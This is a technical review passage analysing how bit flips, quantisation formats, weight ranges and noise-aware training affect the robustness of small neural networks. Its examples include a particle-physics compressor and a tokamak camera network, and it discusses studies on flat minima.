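In affine quantisation, described earlier, a stored integer w represents the real weight S(w − Z). The scale S is often a floating-point number. If a whole layer shares one S and one Z, a bit flip in either alters every weight in the layer.

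The 3-bit affine example from the quantisation section has a scale of 0.1643 and a zero-point of 3. Flipping the leading bit of the zero-point changes it to 7, which lowers every weight by 0.657. For the neuron with inputs 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0, the weighted sum falls by 2.3, from 1.07 to −1.23. Flipping the leading bit of one stored weight would change the sum by at most 1.3 and would not affect the other neurons in the layer. A flip in the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit scale does far more damage because it multiplies all the layer's weights by 2¹²⁸.

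Such flips are rare because few bits are shared. If a layer has n weights of B bits, the fraction of flips that hit the shared numbers is

(B_Z + B_S) / (nB + B_Z + B_S)

where B_Z and B_S are the bit widths of the zero-point and the scale. For 2,064 weights of 8 bits, an 8-bit zero-point and a 32-bit scale, this is 0.24%, or one flip in 414. With 4-bit weights and a 4-bit zero-point it rises to 0.43%, because the layer has fewer weight bits. The shared numbers flip no more often than before, but they account for more of the flips.

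Bacellar and colleagues rank affine quantisation between pure integers and floating point for robustness to bit flips. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) reports that Gongye and Fei injected single flips into quantised networks on an FPGA and found that the scales were single points of failure. A fixed-point ASIC avoids this problem if its wiring sets the power-of-two scale, because it then stores no scale that could flip.

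### Does a network with fewer bits suffer less?

Over the same range of values, the integer formula gives almost the same squared error at 4 bits as at 8. The factor (4^B − 1)/3 is 21,845 at 8 bits and 85 at 4 bits, which is 257 times smaller. But these values are in squared integer steps, and a 4-bit step is 16 times as large as an 8-bit one, so a squared step is 256 times as large.

If the format covers the range from −1 to 1, the step size is 2/2^B. The squared changes from flipping each bit of a weight in turn then add up to

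(4/3) × (1 − 4^(−B))

This is close to 1.33 at any width above 2 bits. The table applies it to a network of 2,000 weights at a BER of 10⁻⁴. The last column gives the sum of the expected squared changes over all the weights, ignoring the tiny bias. The 1-bit row uses the usual binary weights, −1 and 1, so each flip changes a weight by 2.

| Bits per weight | Sum of squared changes over one weight's bits | Average squared change per flip | Expected flips in the network | Expected total |
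|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.33 | 0.17 | 1.6 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 1.33 | 0.22 | 1.2 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.2 | 0.80 |

An average flip does twice as much damage at 4 bits as at 8, but the 4-bit network has half as many bits that can flip, so the expected damage over a given time in the same radiation is almost identical. If a test always flips five bits, the expected total damage is 0.83 at 8 bits and 1.66 at 4 bits. Some of the conflicting claims about precision come from comparing tests with a fixed radiation exposure to tests with a fixed number of flips.

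Large changes are also equally frequent in 4-bit and 8-bit weights, because flips in the four extra bits of an 8-bit weight cause only small changes, as the example in the background section showed. A random upset is therefore more likely to be critical at low precision, as Ma and Bloom say, but this doesn't mean that critical upsets happen more often.

Yayla and Kumar (2026) similarly conclude in *MCEL* that using fewer bits does not necessarily improve tolerance to bit errors, because the larger steps of a low-bit format make each error larger. They compared image classifiers with 1-, 2-, 4- and 8-bit weights at various bit error rates, using quantisation-aware training for all of them so that the training method would not favour one width.

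Binary networks do well in practice, even though 1-bit weights look the worst in the table. One reason is that every binary weight uses the full range, which gives a stronger signal. The mean squared value of a binary weight is 1, compared with about 0.33 for weights spread evenly from −1 to 1. Dividing the expected squared error by the mean squared weight gives about 4p in both cases.

Binary networks usually have binary activations too, so a flipped weight bit changes a neuron's output only if it moves the neuron's sum across the threshold. For a neuron with 256 inputs of ±1, the sum typically has a standard deviation of about 16 across inputs, and a single flip changes it by 2. If the threshold is near the middle of this distribution, only about 5% of flips change the neuron's output for a given input.

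### How the weight range changes the result

The range of the format affects the damage from a flip more than the number of bits does. At a given bit width, doubling the range doubles the change from every flip and quadruples the squared error. *LEAN* (Rahaman and Bhunia, 2026) describes a common 8-bit format in which the largest weight in a layer sets the step size. A sign-bit flip moves any weight in that layer by 128 steps, half the range, even if the weight is tiny. One unusually large weight therefore makes flips more harmful throughout the layer.

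A network tolerates bit flips better if its weights fill more of the quantisation range. Shrinking the weights and the range together does not help, because the signal shrinks as well. Suppose the weights follow a bell curve and the range extends to 3.4 standard deviations, about where the largest of 1,000 weights would lie. If each bit flips with probability p, the expected squared error is about 15p times the mean squared weight. Clipping the weights at two standard deviations and fitting the range to them reduces this to about 6p times. Clipping changes the 5% of weights outside that limit, so the network may need retraining.

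In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) studied networks for low-voltage memory, where error rates can reach 1%. They found that different ways of mapping weights to integers gave almost the same accuracy without faults but very different accuracy with them. Clipping the weights during training also improved robustness, which they attribute to the network relying on more of its weights.

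*MRFI* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared number formats with different ranges on VGG-16, a large image classifier. Two were fixed-point formats that used the same range in every layer, one with 12 fractional bits and one with 13. With either of them, the network began to make many more mistakes at a bit error rate of about 10⁻⁶. It tolerated more bit errors with a format that had a separate range for each layer, and fewer with 32-bit floating point. A comparison of bit widths is therefore hard to interpret without the ranges.

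### Testing format, width, depth, activation and sparsity

Bacellar and colleagues checked their theory with ablations, tests that change one feature of a network at a time. The networks had to recognise handwritten digits, clothing and spoken keywords, and detect faulty machines by sound. The paper lists these four tasks under MLPerf Tiny, a benchmark suite for small devices. The team ran about 100 trials at each error rate, flipping random parameter bits in each trial.

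The test of number formats covered 32-, 16- and 8-bit floating point, 8-, 4- and 2-bit integers, and binary weights. The 32- and 16-bit floating-point networks fell to chance accuracy at a bit error rate (BER) of around 10⁻⁵. Integer networks tolerated considerably higher rates, and binary ones remained usable up to about 10⁻³. At a BER of 10⁻³, the 32- and 16-bit networks had lost roughly 62 percentage points of accuracy on average, while networks built from lookup tables, covered in a later section, had lost almost nothing.

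These results strongly support replacing floating point, but they are a weaker test of the integer formula because the integer networks used affine quantisation with shared scales. Pure integers were not accurate enough even without faults. About 100 trials could also easily miss a flip in a shared scale. If each of two layers has 40 shared bits, then at a BER of 10⁻⁵ one of those 80 bits flips in only 0.08% of trials, so 100 trials have about an 8% chance of including even one such fault.

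The other ablations started from a 32-bit floating-point network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons and ReLU activations.

| Feature | Versions tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 64 to 1,024 hidden neurons | Wider networks failed sooner |
| Depth | 1 to 6 layers | Deeper networks failed sooner |
| Activation | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, sign or step | ReLU failed first and step functions last |
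| Sparsity | 0 to 99% of weights removed | Networks with at least 90% removed lasted longest |

Because the baseline is in floating point, these tests mainly measure how a few enormous weights affect a network. The effects could be much smaller in a fixed-point circuit, where no flip can produce such a weight.

On handwritten digits at a BER of 10⁻⁵, the network with 1,024 hidden neurons lost almost 40 percentage points of accuracy, while the one with 64 remained stable. A simple explanation is that the wider network stores 16 times as many weights, so it would have about eight flips in the highest exponent bit, compared with 0.5 in the narrow one. Bacellar and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the bias term, which grows with the square of the number of inputs. That is doubtful at such a low error rate, because even with 1,024 inputs to a neuron, the bias term for flips in the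 highest exponent bit is at most about 1% of the variance term.

Depth adds errors because every layer has flipped weights of its own and also passes on the errors of earlier layers. If each layer adds a squared error ν and multiplies the incoming error by a gain λ, the squared error after L layers is

ν × (1 − λ^(2L)) / (1 − λ²)

After six layers, this is 2.6ν for a gain of 0.8, 6ν for a gain of 1, and 58ν for a gain of 1.4. Each additional hidden layer of 256 neurons also adds about 65,500 weights, so this test does not separate the effect of depth from that of network size either.

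The activation function determines how much of an error reaches the next layer. If the sign bit of the first weight in the 8-bit neuron flips, the weighted sum falls from 1.07 to 0.07. A ReLU passes on the full error of 1.0. A tanh reduces it to 0.72, because its output falls from 0.79 to 0.07. A step function that returns 1 for any positive sum removes the error, but it also removes real differences between positive sums. In floating point, a ReLU can pass on a value of 10³⁸, which a tanh would limit to 1. In fixed point, the number format already limits the ReLU's output to a far smaller range, so switching to another function should help less.

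Sparsity reduces the damage from flipped bits in two ways. A flipped weight has no effect while its input is zero, and a weight that the designer removes has no bits to flip. The second benefit requires that the removed weight not be stored, because a stored zero can flip to a large value. Bacellar and colleagues compared networks of equal total size, counting the extra storage that sparse networks need, and the sparse ones still did better.

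*The Weight of a Bit*, by contrast, describes simulations by Guillemé and colleagues in which removing more weights from an 8-bit image classifier made it more sensitive to flips, presumably because fewer weights were left to compensate. Both results can be true if each flip does more damage in a sparser network but its smaller memory receives fewer flips. A designer should therefore compare sparse and dense networks at the same BER and clean accuracy.

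### Electromagnetic pulses on a memory chip

*The Weight of a Bit* also compares number formats in a physical experiment. The weights of four image classifiers were loaded into a 4-megabyte memory chip, one chunk at a time, and a small coil one millimetre above the chip fired a single electromagnetic pulse. The damaged weights were then read back, and the network was run with them on a separate graphics processor using 4,096 test images. This separated the effect of damaged weights from that of faults elsewhere in a circuit.

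Each pulse changed about 6% of the bits in the chip for most formats and 7.5% for 8-bit integers. These rates are far above the 10⁻⁴ that an unprotected ECON-T would reach after 22 minutes, so the experiment shows how formats respond to massive corruption, not how often radiation would cause a failure. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly after a pulse on a chunk from the beginning, middle or end of the network.

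| Network and weight format | No pulse | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 8-bit integer | 75.2% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50, 4-bit integer | 74.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 22.2% |
| VGG-11, 32-bit floating point | 68.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| VGG-11, 16-bit floating point | 68.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 62.8% |
| VGG-11, 8-bit integer | 68.2% | 0.2% | 68.1% | 54.1% |
| VGG-11, 4-bit integer | 68.2% | 0.1% | 65.0% | 20.2% |

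The accuracy of floating-point networks almost always fell to chance level. In the 32-bit format, 1.3% of the weights in a chunk became invalid numbers, and others reached about 10³⁸. The one good 16-bit result came from a final chunk of only 1.4 megabytes, so the end column is less reliable than the others.

Among the integer formats, 8 bits did better than 4 throughout. This contradicts the claim that fewer bits are always more robust, but it fits the calculation for a fixed number of flips. A full 4-megabyte chunk receives at least two million flips in either format, but it holds twice as many weights at 4 bits as at 8. One pulse therefore damages a larger share of the 4-bit network, and each corrupted byte damages two weights instead of one. If radiation struck the entire weight memory evenly, the 4-bit network would receive half as many flips, and the result could be different.

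Where the pulse hit mattered even more than the integer width. A pulse on the middle of the 8-bit VGG-11 had almost no effect because one layer there has about 103 million weights, and the pulse altered only about 0.6% of them. The first layers have few weights and every later layer depends on them, so damage there ruined the network in every format.

The faults also followed a regular pattern that reappeared after power cycles and on different days. The pulse overwrote whole rows of memory with the byte 11111110. Four consecutive bytes of this kind form a 32-bit floating-point weight of −1.7 × 10³⁸. *The Weight of a Bit* attributes the resilience of integer weights partly to the fact that such bytes set them to their largest value. But in the two's complement format the paper describes, 11111110 means −2 on a scale from −128 to 127, so the overwritten weight is close to zero. A pulse that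 left 10000000 instead would have set the weight to −128 and could have done much more damage.

The independent-flip formula therefore cannot predict these accuracies, and the experiment cannot give a failure rate for another chip. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026), which applied electromagnetic pulses to a commercial accelerator, warns that fault rates measured on FPGAs do not directly apply to packaged ASICs. An average over random flips also does not limit the worst case. Rahaman and Bhunia note that an attacker who searches for the most damaging bits can reduce a large image classifier to random guessing with a few flips.

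## Comparing bit widths on a particle-physics compressor and a fusion camera

The formulas in the previous section give the same answer for any two networks with the same number format and size, but trained networks can differ. Baldi and colleagues (2025) trained two networks at 3 to 12 bits: the ECON-T particle-physics compressor and a camera network for fusion plasmas. They disturbed the networks' inputs and weights, then compared the damage with the shape of the training loss around each solution. Lower precision made both networks more robust to noisy inputs. It also made the compressor more robust to bit flips in its weights, but made the camera network less robust to them.

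### The fusion camera network

A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold a hot plasma in a ring. Wave-like distortions of the plasma, called magnetohydrodynamic modes, can grow and spoil the confinement. Wei, Forelli and colleagues (2023), in *Low latency optical-based mode tracking with machine learning deployed on FPGAs*, built a network that tracks one of these modes on HBT-EP, a research tokamak at Columbia University. They call it the n = 1 mode, where n is the number of times the distortion repeats around the ring. (Baldi and colleagues describe n as a number density, which is a different quantity.)

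The network takes one camera image and estimates the sine and cosine components of the mode, which together give its amplitude and phase. The correct values came from magnetic sensors. The team trained the network on 76,975 images from 40 plasma discharges and tested it on 9,300 images from five others.

The mode rotates about once every 100 microseconds, so a controller must react several times faster. The network shares an FPGA with the camera-readout logic, which already occupies about a quarter of the lookup tables. Wei and colleagues compared three designs.

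| | Original | Quantised and pruned | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image size in pixels | 128 × 64 | 128 × 64 | 32 × 32 |
| Parameters | 362,730 | 362,730 | 12,910 |
| Bits per parameter | 18 (PTQ) | 8 (QAT) | 7 (QAT) |
| Parameters set to zero | none | 80% | 50% |
| Lookup tables, share of the FPGA | 828% | 400% | 37% |
| Network latency | 64.3 µs | 65.6 µs | 6.6 µs |

Cutting the precision and removing most of the weights halved the number of lookup tables, but the design was still four times too large. It fitted only after the team shrank the image and the first fully connected layer. The final network is slightly less accurate than the two larger ones, but much better than the simpler methods they tried. On the real card, the system takes 17.6 microseconds from camera trigger to control output, of which the network takes 7.7 microseconds.

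Latency and chip resources limit this system, and Wei and colleagues do not list radiation as a constraint. The flip tests below are therefore less urgent for HBT-EP than for ECON-T, but they are still a useful comparison because the camera network has more weights and layers and performs a different kind of task.

### From a pilot to a full comparison

The 2024 pilot covered only ECON-T. Baldi and colleagues plotted the loss around versions of the network with different bit widths and found a jagged surface at 2 bits, fairly smooth ones at 4 and 6 bits, and a sharp, narrow minimum at 8. They also tested many versions with 5% noise on the inputs. From these results they concluded that low precision guides training towards flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. The jagged 2-bit surface shows that this can't hold at every width. The pilot did not establish how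 closely flatness and robustness are related, or whether one causes the other.

For the 2025 study, the team trained three versions of each network, one without a penalty and two with different penalties meant to improve robustness. They trained every version three times at each precision and averaged the results. If they used every whole number of bits from 3 to 12, they trained 180 networks. The instructions for their code on PyPI, the public index of Python software, describe training each network at full precision and then fine-tuning it with QAT.

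The team scored ECON-T with the earth mover's distance, the general measure on which the energy mover's distance described earlier is based. For the camera network, they scored only the amplitude, because phase jumps between −π and π, which networks of this type handle badly. One version of the PyPI page offers the ECON-T data for download but lists the fusion data as "Soon available!", so outsiders could repeat only the ECON-T part of the study at the time.

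The tests used Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise, and flips of the five weight bits ranked most sensitive. A later section explains the ranking.

### Three measures of the shape of the loss

The loss landscape is the training loss as a function of all the weights. Baldi and colleagues plotted it along the directions in which it curves most. When they used random directions, the camera network's loss barely changed over the same distance, so the plot did not show how sharp the minimum was. They also used three numerical measures.

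**The Hessian trace** measures curvature close to the trained solution. It adds up the second derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. If every weight changes by a small independent error with mean zero and variance σ², the loss rises on average by

½ × σ² × trace

Rounding with step size s introduces an error with a variance of about s²/12, which raises the loss by about s²/24 times the trace of the Hessian. For a trace of 100, the increase is 0.065 with a step of 1/8 and 0.00025 with a step of 1/128.

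**Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** measures how similarly two separately trained networks respond to the same m inputs. Their outputs form matrices F and F′, with one row per input. The table FFᵀ records how alike one network's outputs are for each pair of inputs, and CKA compares the two tables:

CKA = C(F, F′) / √(C(F, F) × C(F′, F′))

C(X, Y) = tr(XXᵀ M YYᵀ M) / (m − 1)²

Here M subtracts averages, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A value of 1 means the two tables have the same pattern. For a network with one output, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two sets of predictions, so a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.81. The idea is that training from different random starts reaches similar solutions if the landscape is smooth, but gets stuck at different ones if it is rugged.

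**Mode connectivity** looks for barriers of high loss between two trained networks. A straight line between their weights, θ₀ and θ₂, may cross a barrier that a curved path avoids. The team therefore trains a third set of weights, θ₁, to bend the path:

γ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₀ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁ + t²θ₂, with t running from 0 to 1

They then find the point on the path where the loss differs most from the average loss of the two ends, and subtract the loss at that point from the average. If the ends have losses of 0.20 and 0.24 and the path peaks at 0.52, the score is 0.22 − 0.52 = −0.30. A negative score means there is a barrier, and a score near zero means a good connection. A positive score means the path passes through better solutions than either end, which the original training failed to find.

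### Two penalties and what they cost

Jacobian regularisation limits how strongly a network's output responds to its input. The Jacobian J(x) contains the derivative of every output with respect to every input, and the penalty adds this term to the training loss:

δ × ‖J(x)‖²

Here ‖J(x)‖² is the sum of the squared entries of J(x), and δ sets the penalty's strength. Weak, independent input noise of variance σ² produces a mean squared output error of σ²‖J(x)‖², so the penalty directly reduces this error. For the three-input neuron in the background section, ‖J‖² is 0.7825 when the ReLU is active.

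Orthogonal regularisation adds δ × ‖WᵀW − I‖², which is the penalty from *Defensive Quantization* apart from a factor of two. It depends only on the weights, whereas the Jacobian penalty also depends on the data.

Both penalties can reduce accuracy on clean data. A network that estimates an amplitude must respond to real changes in the image, and a penalty that weakens its response to noise can also weaken its response to those changes. Baldi and colleagues found that the Jacobian penalty caused almost no loss of accuracy on clean data. The orthogonal penalty caused a larger loss, which they warn would be too large for some applications.

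For ECON-T, they set the penalty strength δ to 0.1 for the Jacobian penalty and 10⁻⁵ for the orthogonal penalty. For the camera network, they set δ to 10⁻⁶ for both penalties after comparing results on clean images and on images with 10% Gaussian noise. That choice of δ therefore assumes Gaussian noise, although the penalties themselves assume no particular kind.

### Both networks resist noise at low precision, but only one resists flips

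Baldi and colleagues plot their results without tabulating the scores, so the summary below gives the direction of each effect but not its size.

| Test | ECON-T compressor | Fusion camera network |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on clean data | Higher at 4 bits than at 8 or 12 | Similar at low and high precision |
| Shape of the minimum in the plots | Wider and flatter at 4 bits | Sharper and more jagged at low precision |
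| Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise | Low precision more robust | Low precision more robust |
| Five most sensitive bits flipped | Low precision more robust | High precision more robust |
| Effect of the penalties under noise | Orthogonal helps more than Jacobian | Both help, but only at high precision |

The orthogonal penalty also made ECON-T more robust to bit flips at most bit widths. As input noise increased, ECON-T's error followed the same general pattern up to about 20% noise, then became unpredictable.

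The noise result differs from most of the earlier image tests, in which low precision either hurt or made little difference. Baldi and colleagues say that Lin and colleagues had seen the same benefit, but Lin's networks became easier to fool at low precision under ordinary training, and slightly harder to fool only with the orthogonality penalty. The benefit for the two instrument networks without a penalty is therefore new and needs to be replicated on other instruments. The task may explain the difference, because a compressor or an amplitude estimator can be slightly wrong, while a classifier is either right or wrong.

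### What five flips and three trainings can show

A network stores fewer bits at low precision, so five flips affect a larger share of them. The table's figures are based on the assumption that the camera network was the final version, with 12,910 parameters, and that the memory holds all of them, including zeros.

| Network | Bits per weight | Weight bits | Share flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECON-T | 3 | 6,864 | 0.073% |
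| ECON-T | 12 | 27,456 | 0.018% |
| Fusion camera | 3 | 38,730 | 0.013% |
| Fusion camera | 12 | 154,920 | 0.003% |

If the flips were random, using the same number at every bit width would favour high precision, as the previous section showed. ECON-T did better at low precision despite this bias, which would strengthen its result, but the same bias would weaken the camera network's result.

But the team chose the bits deliberately, which changes the argument. If the five bits are the leading bits of five different weights, the test is equally severe at 3 and 12 bits, provided the range stays the same, because a network has the same number of leading bits at every width and flipping one always moves the weight by half the range. Any difference then comes from the trained weights. The team's description also fits a procedure that flips all the bits of the most sensitive weight before moving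 to the next. Five flips would then damage two weights at 3 bits but only one at 5 bits or more, which again favours high precision.

Choosing the most sensitive bits also makes this a test of a rare event. In ECON-T, flipping the single most sensitive bit did more damage than flipping 100 random ones. At 6 bits per weight, unprotected weight memory would take about 27 hours at the design flux to accumulate 100 flips, and the chance that they would include any particular bit is only 0.7%. The results show how much damage a few flips can do, but they can't give a failure rate.

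With only three trainings per setting, the averages at two bit widths must differ by about 2.3 standard deviations of the individual runs to pass the usual 5% significance test. Steady trends across all ten widths are therefore more trustworthy than any single comparison, such as one that favours 5 bits over 6. The paper also claims a "strong correlation" between loss shape and robustness, but it bases this on only two networks and gives no correlation coefficient.

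The CKA values are also less reliable because the team used only ten outputs per network to save computing time. For a single-output network with a true correlation of 0.9, ten inputs would typically give a CKA between about 0.4 and 0.95. In ECON-T, larger samples lowered the values but kept the same pattern across precisions, which is somewhat reassuring.

### How well the shape of the loss predicts robustness

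Baldi and colleagues' method can avoid testing each network against each disturbance, but it still needs trained networks for every design, although they present it as a way to find robust designs without training and testing many models. The Hessian trace and the loss plots need one trained network per design, CKA needs at least two, and mode connectivity needs two plus a third that the team trained for 30 epochs. The tests take little compute for networks this small, since they involve no training, so avoiding them matters most when nobody knows in advance what the noise will look like.

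None of the three measures matches all the results, even for these two networks. The table shows each measure's prediction, inferred from the trends the paper describes, alongside the actual result.

| Result | Hessian trace | CKA | Barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECON-T resists flips better at low precision | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| Orthogonal beats Jacobian for ECON-T under noise | Agrees | Disagrees | Agrees |
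| The camera network resists noise better at low precision | Agrees | Agrees | Disagrees |
| The camera network resists flips better at high precision | Disagrees | Disagrees | Agrees |
| Penalties help the camera network under noise at high precision | Disagrees | Agrees | No clear prediction |

The fourth row matters most because it concerns the split between the two networks. Baldi and colleagues say that the camera network's trace is consistent with its response to flips, but they also report that the trace rises with precision from 5 bits upwards in all models, which would make the high-precision versions more fragile. Only the barriers match the direction of the observed effect. In the last row, the penalties led the camera network to steeper minima but still made it more robust to noise, and Baldi and colleagues use CKA to explain this. If an engineer can choose the measure after seeing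 the results, the measure can't yet be used to predict robustness.

Another problem is that the trace can change when the network's behaviour does not. For example, suppose a network computes w₂ × max(w₁x, 0), with an input of 1, a correct output of 1 and a loss of ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². With both weights at 1, the trace is w₁² + w₂² = 2. With w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 0.25, the trace is 16.06, but the network gives the same output for every input and so responds identically to noise. If each layer's step size scales with its weights, rounding also causes the same error in both cases. A penalty that rescales the layers could therefore change the trace without changing robustness, and Baldi and colleagues describe no correction for this.

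### The dispute over flat minima

Bacellar and colleagues object to explaining robustness by flat minima. They argue that flatness is a property of one solution trained on one dataset, and that a flat minimum for one dataset does not guarantee robustness on another. They prefer explanations based on design properties that do not depend on the training data, such as the number format, the number of connections and the activation function.

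The objection matters in practice for both instruments. Operators can load new weights into ECON-T, and each new set would need its own flatness measurement. Wei and colleagues report that upgrades to HBT-EP changed the plasma enough to make their dataset and model obsolete before they ran any control experiment. Any flatness measured on the old model would not carry over to a new one.

Flatness is worth measuring because lower precision helps one network and hurts another under bit flips, and a formula based only on the number format cannot explain the difference. An engineer also installs a particular set of weights, so a measurement of those weights is relevant even if it no longer applies after the next update.

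The two approaches also fit together mathematically. For small independent errors, the expected rise in the loss is

½ × Σ Hᵢᵢ × E[(Δwᵢ)²]

where Hᵢᵢ is the second derivative for weight i and E[(Δwᵢ)²] is its expected squared error. The number format determines the error, and the trained solution determines the curvature. For a format that covers −1 to 1, the previous section put the expected squared error at about 1.33p for a bit error rate of p, so the loss should rise by about 0.67 × p × trace at any width above 2 bits. On this account, a difference between bit widths must come from the curvature, the range of the weights, or errors too large for the approximation.

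Most other recent evidence on flatness comes from language models and related systems, and it concerns rounding, not bit flips. An appendix to *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025), a study of models that combine images and text, argues that QAT favours flat minima. Its example is a loss curve for a single weight, with a sharp minimum and a flat one where the loss is higher. Rounding can push the weight out of the sharp minimum but has little effect in the flat one, so training with rounded weights favours the flat one. This would explain the ECON-T result, but the camera network's minima were sharper at low precision, so QAT does not always favour flat minima.

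Measurements on language models give stronger support. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, tracked the effect of PTQ during the training of models with up to 32 billion parameters. The damage from rounding jumped when the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, fell towards the end of training. In a 160-million-parameter model that they trained themselves, the Hessian trace and the rounding damage both stayed steady while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when the rate fell. Higher learning rates led to flatter minima and less damage, even though rounding moved the weights further. The paper still presents the role of curvature as a hypothesis, because changing the learning rate also changes other things.

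*When Flat Minima Fail* (Armstrong, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, based on 154 saved training stages of Pythia-160m, another language model of that size. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was lowest at step 77,000 and changed little afterwards. Over the same period, the increase in perplexity from 4-bit rounding grew from 13% to 517%, while the increase from 8-bit rounding stayed below 1%. Armstrong argues that a model can be in a flat minimum and still fail at 4 bits, and that the small effect of 8-bit rounding suggests the problem is specific to the coarser 4-bit grid.

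The published numbers also fit a simpler explanation. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the increase in loss is the logarithm of the factor by which perplexity rises. The last column compares the increase in loss at the two precisions.

| Training step | Rise in perplexity, 4-bit | Rise in perplexity, 8-bit | Rise in loss, 4-bit relative to 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 9.1% | 0.04% | about 220 times |
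| 77,000 | 12.7% | 0.11% | about 110 times |
| 100,000 | 47.0% | 0.20% | about 190 times |
| 120,000 | 158.4% | 0.56% | about 170 times |
| 143,000 | 517.1% | 0.79% | about 230 times |

In these formats, a 4-bit step is up to 17 times as large as an 8-bit one. With ordinary curvature, the loss rises with the square of the step, so 4-bit quantisation could raise it up to about 290 times as much as 8-bit. The measured ratios are below that limit at every stage, and the 8-bit damage also grew sevenfold after step 77,000. Both would be expected if the minimum was becoming sharper, as Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found in their model. Armstrong reports no curvature measurements that could test this explanation, and notes that the study covers only one model size and one training dataset.

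Armstrong also continued training from step 70,000 with different learning-rate schedules. Repeatedly raising the rate to its maximum made the 4-bit damage worse (16.7% against 12.3%), which seems to contradict the benefit of high learning rates. However, these runs are a poor guide to normal training because they used about 8,000 tokens per step instead of two million, and perplexity rose to about 44 even on the original schedule, compared with 34 in the original training.

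None of these language-model results tests whether flatness protects against flipped bits. Rounding moves a weight within the format's range by at most half a step, while flipping the leading bit moves it 8 steps at 4 bits and 128 steps at 8 bits, which is at least 16 and 256 times as far. Curvature measured at a minimum may be a poor guide to the loss that far away.

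## Training the network to tolerate noise and faults

Engineers can make a network more tolerant of noise and faults by exposing it to them during training. Adding noise to the inputs has much the same effect as penalising large weights. For bit flips in the weights, most of the gain in robustness comes from limiting the weights' range, and flipping bits during training adds a smaller gain.

### Sensor noise in the training data

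The training loop adds a new random disturbance to each example and leaves the correct answer unchanged. A linear model shows the effect exactly. Suppose the model predicts w·x, the correct answer is t, and each input has independent noise n with mean zero and variance σ². The squared error on a noisy input is

(w·x − t)² + 2(w·x − t)(w·n) + (w·n)²

Averaged over the noise, the middle term vanishes and the last becomes a sum over the weights:

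average loss = (w·x − t)² + σ² × (w₁² + w₂² + …)

Training with noise is therefore the same as training on clean data with a penalty on the squared weights. Zhou, Savarese and colleagues, in *SONIQ*, trace this result to Bishop's 1995 work. In a deep network with weak noise, the penalty is roughly the Jacobian penalty from the previous section.

The penalty can bias a measurement. Suppose a model with one weight must reproduce a signal of variance 1 from readings with noise of σ = 0.5. The best weight is 0.8, which gives a mean squared error of 0.20 on noisy data, compared with 0.25 for a weight of 1. But the output for every clean reading is then 20% too small. This affects an instrument that reports an amplitude, though it may not affect a classifier.

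The penalty depends on how noise is correlated between channels as well as on its size. Suppose two neighbouring channels have weights 1 and −1. If their noise is independent, the penalty is 2σ², but if both pick up the same interference, it cancels and the penalty is zero. With weights 1 and 1, the shared interference gives a penalty of 4σ². Training with independent noise gives both sets of weights the same penalty, so it does not favour the set that cancels shared interference over the one that amplifies it.

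The noise model also depends on whether the network is meant for one chip or many. The pixel chip in the background section has 55 electrons of random noise and a threshold spread of 78 electrons, which combine to about 95 electrons. A network meant for every chip of that design should be trained with the combined spread. If engineers have measured one chip's thresholds, they can train a network for that chip with those thresholds and 55 electrons of noise.

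Klachko, Mahmoodi and Strukov (2019), in *Improving Noise Tolerance of Mixed-Signal Neural Networks*, tested how errors in the noise model used in training affect accuracy. Their image classifier was designed for a chip that multiplies with analogue currents, where the noise grows with the current. At the lowest current setting, accuracy was 14.9% with ordinary training and 65.3% with an accurate noise model. Clipping the signals as well raised it to 73.5%. Setting the noise variance just 20% too high or too low reduced accuracy. One generic noise model, which multiplied each value by a random factor and set some values to zero, never gave higher accuracy than training without noise.

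Training a network to tolerate disturbed inputs doesn't also make it tolerate hardware faults. *Mind the Scaling Factors* reports that networks trained to resist adversarial inputs failed more easily under hardware faults than networks trained normally. The resilient and fragile networks also had very different quantisation scales.

### Flipping weight bits during training

Quantisation-aware training (QAT) exposes a network to rounding errors. Zhou and colleagues' method replaces rounding with random noise early in training to determine how few bits each channel needs. But rounding changes a weight by at most half a quantisation step, so neither method prepares the network for the much larger error caused by a flipped leading bit.

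Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, developed a method for training networks to tolerate bit errors. They wanted to run memory at low voltage, which saves energy but causes such errors. Tolerating a bit error rate (BER) of 1% would save about 30% of the memory's energy. Most instruments face much lower error rates. At its design flux, an unprotected ECON-T would take about 37 hours without a rewrite to reach 1%. The main test network had 5.5 million weights and classified CIFAR-10 photographs. At 8 bits per weight, a 1% BER flips about 440,000 of its bits.

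The method starts with the number format. The table gives accuracy for several 8-bit formats, averaged over 50 random patterns of flips.

| Format | No flips | 0.05% of bits flipped | 0.5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One range for the whole network | 95.4% | 14.0% | 9.3% |
| One symmetric range per layer | 95.6% | 94.5% | 75.2% |
| Asymmetric range per layer, signed integers | 95.6% | 93.5% | 59.2% |
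| Asymmetric range per layer, unsigned integers | 95.6% | 93.0% | 83.0% |
| Same, with rounding to the nearest value | 95.7% | 94.9% | 88.7% |

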